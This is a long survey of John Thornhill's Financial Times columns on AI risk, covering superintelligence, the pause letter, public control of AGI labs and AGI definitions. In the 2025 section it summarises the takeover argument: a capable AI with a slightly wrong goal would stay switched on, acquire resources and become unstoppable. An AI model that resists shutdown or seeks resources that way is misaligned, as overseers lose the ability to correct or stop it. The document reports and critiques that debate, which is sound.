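# John Thornhill's Financial Times columns on AI and its risks

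## The columnist and his AI columns before ChatGPT

John Thornhill is innovation editor of the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, where he writes a weekly opinion column on technology and its effects on companies, governments and private life. He has written regularly about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2016, more than six years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

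Thornhill came to AI from politics and foreign news. He joined the Financial Times in 1988 as a graduate trainee, according to NGMF's short biography *John Thornhill*, or in 1989, according to the podcast Media Focus. He has a master's degree in Soviet politics, reported from Moscow in the 1990s, held senior posts covering Europe and Asia, and became deputy editor in 2012. When he became innovation editor in January 2016, the job had as much to do with the newspaper as with technology. The Drum's *Financial Times appoints first ever innovation editor to maximise digital presence* (2016) reported that he would oversee the global comment team while the FT changed how it commissioned and published opinion. *Episode 1925* of the podcast Keen On America introduced him as the founder of Sifted, an FT-backed site about European start-ups, so he has a stake in the health of the technology industry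 he writes about, at least in Europe.

Thornhill's columns are short. The September 2022 column discussed at the end of this section is roughly 700 words long and has a typical structure: an anecdote, two or three people he has interviewed or read, a proposal from one of them, and a verdict in the last line. Much of his other material comes from books and conferences. In such a short form, a large claim may get a single sentence and no evidence. The originals are behind the FT's paywall, so this account relies on columns that other sites have reprinted or syndicated, along with a few longer pieces and quoted extracts.

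### The terms of the argument

Most of the systems in these columns are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the start of a sentence, a model calculates how likely each possible continuation is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. At sufficient scale, this produces essays, answers to questions and working computer code. Generative AI is the broader term for systems that produce text, images, code or sound. AI laboratories, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are the companies that build the most capable of these systems.

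The AI laboratories hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Some researchers think such a system would pose an existential risk, meaning that humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future.

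The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind* describes people concerned about AI as already split into two camps in 2017, when the philosopher Iason Gabriel joined DeepMind. The AI safety camp feared that a future superintelligence would escape human control, and often looked for technical remedies. The AI ethics camp focused on present harms such as biased facial recognition, exploitation and the concentration of corporate power. Thornhill's early writing draws on both, apparently without choosing between them.

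### Weapons and superintelligence in 2016

One of Thornhill's first columns on AI, *Arguments against the use of such machines by armed forces are blurred*, was about killer robots. He wrote it in the first half of 2016 and opened with an imaginary assault on Raqqa, then held by the jihadist group Isis. A swarm of flying robots uses face recognition to find and kill the group's commanders, and few soldiers or civilians die. Thornhill wrote that many AI researchers would still object, and cited their open letter of July 2015. They warned that autonomous weapons were years away rather than decades, that factories could make them cheaply, and that the weapons would reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. The researchers wanted a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control.

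Thornhill accepted the moral case for a ban, citing Jody Williams, the Nobel peace laureate who campaigned against landmines, who argued that nobody should give a machine the power of life and death. He also worried about proliferation, about who would answer for mistakes, and about whether cheaper wars would mean more wars. But he thought the case was clearer in a philosophy seminar than on a battlefield. Armies already used robots with limited autonomy to clear mines, dispose of bombs and shoot down missiles, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, expected spending on military robots to reach $7.5bn a year by 2018. Many designs fall between a drone that finds a target and waits for a person to press the button and one that does not wait. A ban has to draw a line among them, and the open letter's phrase "meaningful human control" does not define where.

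In July 2016 Thornhill turned to the larger fear of losing control of AI, in a long interview with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Artificial intelligence* (Thornhill, 2016) explains plainly what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to make sure that machines more capable than people keep doing what people want. Bostrom justifies working on this problem by expected value. He argues that even a small probability of extinction, multiplied by everything extinction would destroy, including all the people who might otherwise live later, outweighs the benefit of curing cancer or ending extreme poverty. Many people reject or doubt the argument's two premises, that lives that may never begin count for nearly as much as present ones and that research done now can lower the probability of extinction.

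Bostrom told him that some critics of the book thought the control problem was easy or unlikely ever to arise, while others thought it was insoluble. Both groups could conclude that nobody needed to act yet, whereas Bostrom thought the problem might be hard but soluble if able mathematicians started early. "The position is not sensitive to one's level of optimism," he said, since some precautions make sense whether the risk is 1 per cent or 80 per cent. That is true of precautions that require little sacrifice, but the difference between 1 and 80 per cent matters a great deal when deciding whether to take more drastic ones, such as slowing the technology down.

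Thornhill also quoted an unnamed Oxford colleague of Bostrom's, who would not have put runaway superintelligence among the top ten threats to humanity and called it a problem for the second half of the century. He reported an estimate by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, based on a survey of leading researchers, of a 10 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100. He then gave reasons to distrust confident forecasts in either direction. Citing the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, he recounted how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, a day before Leo Szilard worked out in principle how to release it. In 2014, experts had expected a machine to need another decade to beat the best human player of the board game Go, but DeepMind's AlphaGo program won in March 2016. However,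 AI had also gone through "winters", long stretches in which early promise came to little.

Two passages in the interview with Bostrom are relevant to Thornhill's later writing. In the first, Thornhill reported that some academics worried that private corporations rather than universities were doing too much of the leading research, and he asked whether such technology belonged in the hands of rich companies "more concerned with commercial opportunity than disseminating knowledge". Bostrom had nearly the opposite worry, that research could be published too freely, because openness also helps despots and careless rivals. He was not convinced by the promise of OpenAI, then a new non-profit, to share its work. In the second passage, Bostrom thought it "premature" to regulate AI in general, though he saw a role for rules on self-driving cars, data privacy and surveillance. Thornhill left that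 view unchallenged in the interview, but by 2022 he was no longer willing to do so.

### Tools, not colleagues

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against Bostrom's position when Thornhill interviewed him about his 2017 book on the evolution of minds. Afflictor's *John Thornhill*, a blog's collection of extracts from Thornhill's FT work, includes part of the interview. Dennett accepted that superintelligence was logically possible and that a machine could in principle be conscious, since people are themselves "robots made of robots made of robots". But he called superintelligence a "pernicious fantasy" that drew attention away from a nearer problem, the human habit of crediting machines with more understanding than they have, which friendly names and personas for digital assistants make worse.

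Dennett's legal remedy was to license and bond the users of AI systems, which means making them put up money against the harm they might do. Insurers would then have a reason to force manufacturers to disclose every known weakness, much as drug companies list side-effects. The scheme needs only a person or firm that a court can hold liable, not a theory of machine minds or a forecast about superintelligence. It also assumes that the machine stays a tool its owner can unplug at any time, which Bostrom doubted.

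Thornhill agreed with Dennett at least on how people should treat machines. *The True Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis, 2017) quotes a 2017 column in which he described meeting Sophia, a robot with a "mesmerising" lifelike face. He thought people should treat such machines as technological tools that exist to do their bidding, and dismissed the "cutesy human stuff" as false advertising. Liability also comes up in another extract that Afflictor reproduces, on driverless cars. Thornhill listed five obstacles to their spread, all of which concern people and institutions rather than engineering: people's reluctance to give up control, drivers' attachment to their cars, the higher safety standard that the public demands of robots, the loss of driving jobs, and the question of whether the owner, carmaker or software developer pays for a crash.

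Thornhill's earliest openly available article about a large language model was more or less a joke. He wrote it in December 2020 for Sifted, not the FT, about GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on text from the internet at a cost of about $12m. The staff drafted opening lines for imaginary conversations between well-known technology figures, and a developer, Sid Bharath, had the model continue them. Thornhill (2020) printed the results unedited in *10 tech luminaries in conversation (as imagined by GPT-3)*. Some are funny. In one, Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition chief, accepts a cookie from the head of Google. In another, the founder of the office company WeWork fondly remembers the day it went public in November 2017, though it had not gone public. Thornhill called the model "scarily powerful" and its results "astonishingly good, but predictably bad". He also reported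 critics' fear that it would flood the world with "semantic garbage", a worry he developed at more length two years later.

### "Smarter machines risk creating dumber humans"

*Smarter machines risk creating dumber humans* (Thornhill, 2022), published on 15 September 2022, sums up his position before ChatGPT. The column begins with an exchange between Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior researcher at Google, and LaMDA, a chatbot that Google had built on a large language model. Agüera y Arcas asked LaMDA whether it was a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves just like a person but has no consciousness. It replied, "Of course not." Asked how anyone could know, it said that he would have to take its word for it, and that he could not prove he was not a zombie either.

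The retort makes a respectable philosophical point, because behaviour alone cannot settle whether anyone is conscious, but it is very weak evidence about LaMDA. A program that continues text plausibly will produce a plausible reply to a question that people have often discussed in writing, whether or not it has an inner life. Thornhill concluded that such models work like fast auto-complete, with no memory and no sense of history or identity, and he quoted Agüera y Arcas's own word for what LaMDA was doing, "bullshitting".

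Thornhill was troubled by the models' spread from the laboratory into marketing, finance, scientific research and healthcare, and he thought the critical question was how closely anyone should control them. His evidence for the benefits came from Kunle Olukotun, a Stanford professor and co-founder of SambaNova Systems, which sells AI services, and from one of its customers, the Hungarian bank OTP. The bank planned automated call-centre agents and personalised services for its 17mn retail customers. Both sources had a stake in the technology, one as seller and the other as buyer, and they described plans and expectations more than results.

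On the harms, he quoted Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, who said that the models were "designed to be devious". They could harm individuals through biased outputs, learned from biased historical data, and through invasions of privacy, since a model can extract scattered digital details about a person and bots can reshape that person's image online. Society could become less able to tell what is true. Véliz compared information to money, which people trust while counterfeits are rare. Once there is more fake money than real, the system breaks down. These are the concerns of the ethics camp. Superintelligence, the main subject of the Bostrom interview, does not come up.

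Thornhill offered two remedies, both proposed by others. Véliz wanted randomised controlled trials before any release, as for medicines. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centred AI wanted an expert review board to set norms and agree common rules of access. The board would address a dilemma he had noticed in the industry over how widely to share models. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let only known users reach their strongest models, while Meta and the research group EleutherAI shared theirs more widely. Wider sharing helps outsiders find flaws but also gives unscrupulous people access. He closed by doubting that democracy would win its race against disruption without "effective collective governance". He did not say who would appoint the board or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

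The drug-trial proposal is poorly suited to measuring some of these harms. A trial gives a product to one randomly chosen group, withholds it from another and compares the two. This works for a pill because it mostly affects the patient who takes it. But counterfeit information also reaches people who have never used the model, so the comparison group would be harmed too and the trial would miss much of the damage.

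The headline refers to dumber humans, but Thornhill gives them only one sentence in the column and cites no study or example to support it. On a generous reading, he meant that a public surrounded by fakes knows less, which Véliz's analogy does support. The more natural reading is that people who let machines think for them lose the ability to think for themselves.

Later writers have given that second reading a mechanism, cognitive offloading. No More Marking's *Are we living in a stupidogenic society?* explains it with the example of chess. Nobody can plan a strategy without first learning how the pieces move, and a device that does the simple parts removes the practice needed for the harder ones. The post quotes a paper on AI and education by Oakley and colleagues, who connect offloading with the reversal of the Flynn effect, the long rise in average intelligence-test scores during the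 twentieth century. Habitual offloading, they write, "may cause certain 'mental muscles' to atrophy". Their caution is important because scores had begun to fall in some countries well before chatbots existed. The decline alone therefore cannot show that chatbots are to blame, although older devices could have contributed to it.

Other researchers blame how people use the tools. One at Stony Brook University told New Scientist that AI was not necessarily making people stupid, but that people might be using it stupidly. The FT editorial *The risk of letting AI do your thinking* made a similar argument when ChatGPT had a reported 700mn weekly users. Thornhill's headline therefore looks like a reasonable hypothesis that he had not justified in 2022, and it probably holds for some habits of use and not for others. Véliz's trials would also suit this worry better than any other in his column,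 because researchers can give a chatbot to half of a group of students, take it away after a term, and test everyone unaided.

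## 2023 and 2024: the pause letter and the case for public control

After ChatGPT's release, Thornhill wrote two columns within three weeks in spring 2023 about who should control the companies building such systems. *Multiple red flags are not yet slowing the generative AI train* (Thornhill, 2023) came out on 30 March, and The Irish Times reprinted it a week later. He was responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories wanted AI laboratories to stop developing their most advanced models for six months, until better oversight was in place.

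Thornhill saw three elements in the controversy. The first, and the easiest to dismiss, was the moral panic that greets almost every new technology. Church elders opposed even Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod, fearing it would interfere with the "artillery of heaven". The second was self-interest. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to work with outsiders on safety, but it switched to a capped-profit model in 2019, and had since taken large investments from Microsoft and become more closed. Some of its critics, though, were rivals who stood to gain if it slowed down. The third, which Thornhill took most seriously, was that many experts who knew the latest systems well were worried, just as Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon were shrinking their ethics teams.

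Thornhill asked for independent expert institutions that could audit AI companies' algorithms and restrict their use, but he did not endorse the pause. His proposal went further than the review board he had favoured in September 2022, which was to set norms but had no stated power to stop anyone.

### Good's argument

The second column, *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age* (Thornhill, 2023), appeared on 20 April, and Today in the Markets carries the full text. It opens with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who speculated in 1964 about machines cleverer than people. Good reasoned that an ultra-intelligent machine would be better than any person at intellectual work, including designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than any that people could design, and that machine could design an even better one. An "intelligence explosion" would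 follow, and the first ultra-intelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good's argument supports the step to one improved machine fairly well, but an intelligence explosion also depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If each gain is half the size of the one before (1, then 1/2, then 1/4), the total never passes 2, however many machines follow. If the gains stay the same size or grow, the total has no limit. Good's reasoning is not enough to determine which of these would happen, and Thornhill does not raise the question.

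Good also attached a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd because people would have to trust the machine's advice on how to control it before they had an independent way to check that advice. Thornhill took his headline from this passage, but by his last line he is treating docility as a challenge of governance. Governments can decide who may build such a machine and who inspects it, but they cannot make it docile by law. Making it docile is the technical control problem that Bostrom had described to Thornhill in 2016, and the column barely addresses it.

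To show that Good's idea no longer seemed fantastical, Thornhill quoted an unnamed founder of a leading AI company, who said that a few conceptual breakthroughs might still be missing but that it was no longer "absolutely crazy" to believe in AGI by 2030. This is thin evidence, because a founder has an interest in making AGI sound close and "not crazy" is compatible with almost any probability. The survey that Thornhill cited in 2016 had already put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2030 at 10 per cent. It was perhaps more telling that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had just told CBS News that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

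### The pause letter and its critics

By 20 April more than 27,000 people had signed the pause letter, up from about 1,100 when Thornhill first wrote about it. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups who signed it, described the row over the letter in an essay for the FT's magazine, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. The letter asked for a halt to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Some signatures were fake, and some researchers whose work the letter cited said they disagreed with it. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work underlying modern AI, Yoshua Bengio signed, Yann LeCun mocked the letter, and Geoffrey Hinton was somewhere in between.

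The laboratories did not pause. Six months would have been too short to solve the control problem, so the value of a pause depended on how governments used the time. In March Thornhill had compared their efforts so far to "waving a small red flag at an accelerating train", which gives little reason to think they would have used six months well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter asked for far too little. Writing in Time, he argued that if nothing changed, the most likely result of building superhumanly smart AI was that "literally everyone on Earth will die", an argument he and Nate Soares expanded into a book in 2025. He wanted all research towards AGI shut down, with strict monitoring of advanced chips and, if necessary, air strikes on data centres that defied the ban. Thornhill called this "hyperventilating talk". Thornhill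 reported Yudkowsky's conclusion and his most startling proposal but none of his reasons, so readers of the column cannot judge whether the alarm is justified.

The letter also drew an angry reply from researchers concerned with present harms. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired after they warned about bias in its models, wrote the reply with Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. They said that talk of "a fantasised AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" distracted people from companies' exploitative practices, and they wanted regulation to concentrate on transparency, accountability and the treatment of workers. Their argument assumes that time spent on the risk of extinction leaves less time for bias. That is plausible for a parliament with a crowded timetable, but less so for a data-protection office, whose job is the same whatever people believe about superintelligence.

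Thornhill explained the quarrel with the help of John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, who regretted that the AI safety and AI ethics camps seemed to be "engaged in internecine warfare". Tasioulas thought they were mostly arguing about different things, the safety camp about the technology itself and the ethics camp about the society and economy around it.

This is only partly right. The camps also disagree about a matter of fact, whether anyone is likely to build AGI, and if nobody is, effort spent on controlling it is wasted. But they agree more than the word "warfare" suggests. Hogarth quoted Gebru's advice to build well-defined systems for limited purposes and not to "attempt to build a God", and noted that many safety researchers had been giving similar advice.

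Two professors from Tasioulas's institute were warier of expert alarm in *Time is running out* (The Sunday Times, 7 May 2023). They wrote that people should take AI experts' fears seriously but remember that experts are human, and so prone to doom-mongering and to awe at powerful technology. This weakens the point Thornhill had stressed most in March. But people in awe of a technology may also exaggerate its benefits, so the warning applies equally to the founder who thought AGI by 2030 was not crazy.

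### Advice to regulators

Thornhill told policymakers to take both sets of worries seriously and handle them separately. To address immediate harms, he said, every regulator should work out how AI affects its own field, enforce existing rules on human rights, privacy, data and competition, and consider how to update them. For the longer term, he wanted a debate about "more radical approaches".

The first half of this advice is sound. It needs no new agency and no forecast about AGI, and existing regulators can already investigate and punish. The second half is weaker because of its timing. If AGI was conceivable by 2030, the longer term was less than seven years away, and governments can easily spend that long negotiating a new international institution. Anyone who believed the founder's date needed more than a debate, while those who doubted it could argue that even a debate was premature.

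### A Cern for AGI

Thornhill drew the radical approaches from Hogarth's essay, published about a week earlier. Hogarth wanted legislators to question the heads of the laboratories under oath about when they expected to reach AGI, what security problems they had found in their models, and what evidence they had that they understood how the systems work. Independent experts would cross-examine them. Thornhill also backed Hogarth's larger idea, a collaborative international agency to research AGI, modelled on Cern, the European particle physics laboratory. He called it "a smart idea" but found it hard to imagine how anyone could create one quickly.

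Hogarth described a thought experiment he called the Island, in which experts would try to build AGI only inside a highly secure site with no connection to outside networks. Every other attempt would be illegal, and a system could leave the site for commercial use only once it was provably safe. AI for narrow purposes would go through something like the approval process for new drugs. He cited Cern as a precedent for removing the profit motive from potentially dangerous research and giving the work to an intergovernmental body.

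Hogarth was an unusual advocate for this, because he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and owned a small stake in Anthropic. By his count, fewer than 100 researchers at the main AGI laboratories in 2021 worked on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human values. They made up 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and about 7 per cent of OpenAI's. Anthropic's share was 42 per cent, but he thought even Anthropic was "locked in the same race".

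Thornhill's case for public control rests on his claim, near the end of the column, that it is "madness" to believe that profit-driven companies alone would safeguard society's interests in the pursuit of AGI, however remote the possibility. Tasioulas quoted the line approvingly on Twitter the next day. It is hard to disagree with, mostly because of the word "alone", since few industries that can kill people are left to regulate themselves. But the claim supports any form of outside control, including the auditors Thornhill had asked for in March and testimony under oath. To justify an international laboratory, he would have to show that it would be safer than companies under strict regulation, and he does not compare the two.

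Thornhill's argument that an international laboratory would end the private race is the best reason to think it would be safer. Companies that fear losing to a rival have a reason to skimp on testing, and a single laboratory would not. However, his summary leaves out Hogarth's ban on everyone else, without which the laboratory would be one more competitor. Somebody would have to find and stop the people who broke that ban, and Hogarth himself wanted governments to regulate access to the most powerful chips. Yudkowsky's monitored chips and threatened air strikes are a more violent answer to the same problem, so Thornhill was praising a plan while mocking an extreme version of the enforcement it would need.

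Cern is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Particle physics offered hardly any profit, so Cern did not have to take it away from companies. Cern also publishes its findings, whereas the Island would have to keep its most important ones secret. Moving researchers to a public laboratory would also leave the control problem unsolved. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky would expect the laboratory to build the same lethal machine, perhaps a few years later, and anyone who agrees with Gebru would think public money was going to a project that nobody should attempt.

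Another objection is that the idea is geopolitically naive. The investor George Soros made a general form of this objection in Project Syndicate's *The AI Apocalypse?*, arguing that the incentives to cheat are so strong that rules on AI would have to be "globally enforceable", which he thought unattainable. Thornhill partly concedes this when he admits that the agency would be hard to create quickly, but he treats the difficulty as one of speed, while Soros argues that states might never want to comply.

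Hogarth tried to answer the worry about China. He thought the Communist party was unlikely to let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping, and that American chip restrictions would in any case stop China racing ahead. The second argument has weakened as Chinese laboratories have closed much of the gap. Neither argument gives Beijing or Washington a reason to hand its best researchers to a common institution.

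The summits that followed gave some support to both sides. Delegates to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, had wars in Ukraine and the Middle East on their minds, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023) they still acted because they recognised how fast the most advanced systems were improving. The mood had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a draft statement without firm commitments and cites a Times report that the United States had insisted the statement mention neither existential risk nor the United Nations. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about AI safety.

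No international laboratory of the kind Hogarth described exists. Governments took up smaller, national versions of the idea. The Tony Blair Institute proposed a British national laboratory that would work with companies and other countries on safe development. By September 2023 Hogarth chaired the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the record of a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing. The taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, could study the companies' models but had no power to take over their research. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) still described controls on AI as largely in the hands of the firms developing it, and reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a new American-led regulatory regime. An FT column reprinted in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) suggested that the United States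 and China negotiate a disarmament treaty. A treaty requires less of governments than a shared laboratory does, because each side keeps its own researchers, but it needs the same ability to detect cheating.

### Optimists and sceptics

Later in 2023 Thornhill asked readers to hear the optimists too. His column discussed the Pessimists Archive, which collects old newspaper alarms about new technologies, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who later gave evidence beside Hogarth at the Lords hearing. The column appeared no earlier than about May 2023, because it followed Daniel Dennett's essay in The Atlantic, which Crooked Timber (2023) placed "a few weeks" before 10 June. Dennett had dismissed fears of superintelligence in 2017 but now warned that "counterfeit digital people" could destroy civilisation. This warning was stronger than before, but it grew out of his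 old complaint about machines that pass for human.

The archive helps counter panic, but it can't show how often alarms turn out to be wrong, because it collects alarms that now look silly and leaves out those that proved right. Thornhill himself had used the story of Rutherford and atomic energy in 2016 to make the opposite point to the archive's.

Thornhill turned to the business case in *The sceptical case on generative AI*, published on 17 or 18 August 2023. The column discussed investors' bets on companies that could apply generative models to real-world problems, and used the French start-up Pathway (2023) as an example. Just Two Things' *24 August 2023. AI* (2023) summarises a much harsher case that the American technologist Gary Marcus was making that month. Marcus argued that valuations assumed markets worth trillions of dollars, while actual revenue from generative AI was rumoured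 to be in the hundreds of millions. The models still made things up, and he saw no concrete reason to expect a fix soon. He feared that governments were building policy around a transformation that might not come, when they should be protecting consumers from the products already on sale.

Marcus was too pessimistic about the industry's revenue, which has since grown enormously. But his argument for consumer protection didn't depend on the industry failing, since people need protection from a successful product at least as much as from an unsuccessful one. Marcus had also signed the pause letter. His doubt that AGI was near was compatible with wanting the laboratories to slow down.

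That autumn, Thornhill and his colleague Madhumita Murgia presented a five-part series of the FT podcast Tech Tonic that included all these factions. The first episode, *Superintelligent AI*, featured Bengio, LeCun and Yudkowsky on whether superintelligence threatened humanity. The second, on regulation, featured Bender, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. In early 2024 Thornhill spoke to Andrew Keen at the DLD technology conference, in an interview that Keen billed as separating truth from fiction in "today's AI hysteria". Thornhill's 2023 columns were more sympathetic than that phrase suggests to people worried about AI, apart from Yudkowsky.

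### The OpenAI board crisis

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 tested his distrust of self-regulation. A non-profit board still formally controlled the company, which gave people with no duty to maximise profit the final say over a commercial business. On 17 November the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for a lack of "consistent candor" with its members, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. Most of the staff then threatened to leave unless he came back. 80,000 Hours reports that after several days of negotiation, Altman returned, three people left the board and a compromise board took over.

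Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, concluded that a society that wants to slow the technology down will have to do it through government regulation. The episode supports Thornhill's claim that companies cannot be left to police themselves, although less directly than the headlines implied. The board's stated complaint was about candour, so nobody can say that it lost a fight over a dangerous model. It had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not enforce the decision, because the company was worth little without its employees, who could easily find work elsewhere. An international laboratory would face the same threat from its own researchers as long as private laboratories could hire them.

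## 2025: doubts about AGI and the money behind it

In 2023 Thornhill asked who should control the companies trying to build AGI. By 2025 the FT's columns on the subject had turned to whether those companies could say what they were building, and whether it would ever repay the investment in it.

### Defining AGI

The bluntest of these columns, from October 2025, called the quest for AGI "the unfathomable in pursuit of the indefinable", after Oscar Wilde's line about fox hunting. Thornhill probably wrote it, but the Irish Times reprint, *Not even generative AI's developers fully understand how their models work*, has an FT copyright line and no byline. The evidence that he wrote it is stylistic. The column complains of "hyperventilating", a word Thornhill had used of Yudkowsky in 2023. It also quotes an unnamed researcher who thinks AGI is still a few conceptual breakthroughs away, and Thornhill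 had cited an unnamed founder with a similar view in 2023.

The "indefinable" half of the charge is easier to check. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that act largely on their own and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply that definition, somebody has to decide which work counts. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made this objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She said that what is economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If nursing and bricklaying count, a program that outperforms every lawyer and programmer may still fall short.

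The wording of a question also has a large effect on forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person. When the question was about the full automation of labour instead, the median answer moved by more than 69 years.

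In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, as Goldman (2025) recalled in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. By August he was telling CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Sun (2025) in *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance*. The October column treats this as a concession from someone who had signed $1tn of deals for computing power that year. Altman risked little by making it, because nobody can show that OpenAI has failed to build AGI without an exact definition of the term. Hanna and Bender (2025) had argued in June, in *The Myth of AGI*, that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of the people who offer them.

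A speaker on an FT panel that Thornhill chaired went further and called AGI a category error, the mistake of treating one kind of thing as another, as in asking what the number seven weighs. The speaker's undated account on the website of the consultancy AlixPartners ends with a prediction for 2025, which suggests it was written in late 2024. Thornhill had offered the panel an AI system's definition of AGI, an AI that can "think, learn and understand like a human", and called it pretty acceptable. The speaker answered that less than a fifth of what the human brain does corresponds to anything AI does, and that the rest is running a body, regulating emotions, dealing with other people and sustaining consciousness.

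This argument is strong against the definition Thornhill read out but weak against the one in OpenAI's charter, which compares results. People can compare the results of very different things; they can say, for example, that a car is faster than a horse. The speaker made such a comparison too, by recommending the term "powerful AI" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose definition includes being smarter than a Nobel prizewinner. The speaker expected Amodei's term to replace "AGI" during 2025, but it did not.

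### If AGI comes, and if it doesn't

The October column argues that even if readers accept OpenAI's definition, they should worry both about what happens if the companies achieve AGI and about what happens if they don't. On the risks of achieving it, the column cites OpenAI's own warnings of misuse and drastic accidents, and reports that insurers were reluctant to offer the industry comprehensive cover. That reluctance is a problem for Daniel Dennett's 2017 proposal, which relied on insurers to make manufacturers disclose their products' weaknesses, because insurers can't demand disclosure from companies they refuse to cover.

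The column also mentions *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and says that the title pretty much sums up the argument, though the title gives only the conclusion. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, outlined the usual reasoning behind such fears in a report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). It is hard to specify a goal exactly, so a very capable system may well end up with a slightly wrong one. Whatever its goal, the system will do better by staying switched on and acquiring resources, and people may then be unable to stop it. Each step is open to dispute.

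The column's evidence that AGI may not come soon is a survey in the same report. The column says that 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought current approaches were unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey mostly records academic opinion, because two-thirds of respondents gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent gave a corporate research laboratory. About a fifth of all respondents were students.

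The question was about "scaling up current AI approaches", which roughly means applying more computing power and data to existing methods. Respondents were not asked when AGI would arrive. Someone could have answered "very unlikely" whether they expected the one missing idea to turn up within a year or thought AGI was centuries away.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 per cent answered those on reasoning and 31 per cent those on robots and other AI with a body. According to the chapter on robots, this kind of self-selection can bias the results. The 76 per cent is therefore probably a share of a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI. Whether that group had more enthusiasts or more sceptics is unknown.

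The panel of 24 researchers behind the report gave more specific reasons for doubt. They thought current systems struggled with long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not keep learning after training, and had nothing like a person's memory of particular events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. These claims are more useful than the headcount because researchers can test each new model for the same faults.

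Thornhill concludes that the stock market appears to rest on the opposite belief. That is too strong, because a company can earn a great deal from a program that falls well short of AGI, as long as the program does something customers need.

### Asking what the machine does

Thornhill drew much of his October column from a conference held by the University of Southampton and the Royal Society. Shannon Vallor, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, said there that people should stop asking whether a machine is intelligent and ask "what exactly does the machine do?" Alan Kay, a computing pioneer then aged 85, also spoke. AI had helped to detect his cancer in a scan, and he called it a lifesaver. But he thought software engineers had the same duty of care as people who design bridges and aeroplanes, and he worried that AI companies could not always explain their models' results. Kay's demand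 depends on Vallor's, because engineers certify a bridge for a stated load and could not certify an AI system for a purpose as vague as general intelligence.

Thornhill had already written about an attempt to answer Vallor's question for one use of chatbots. *We are the gremlins in the AI machine* (Thornhill, 2025), published on 26 June, covered a study in which Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne, Adam Mahdi and colleagues looked at members of the public asking a chatbot for medical advice. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

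The researchers recruited 1,298 people, chosen to represent UK adults (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*). Doctors wrote the scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as see a GP or go to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used its normal resources, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no person involved. The results in the table come from Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, except for the control group's advantage in identifying conditions, which comes from Blackburn's *Bot-ched advice* (2025).

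| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | better than people using a model | no worse than people using a model |

Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points when a person was involved. Participants often left out information the models needed. The models gave very different answers to slightly different wordings, and mixed good advice with bad. Blackburn reports that a model often suggested the right diagnosis at some point, but that the person no longer considered it a real possibility by the end of the conversation.

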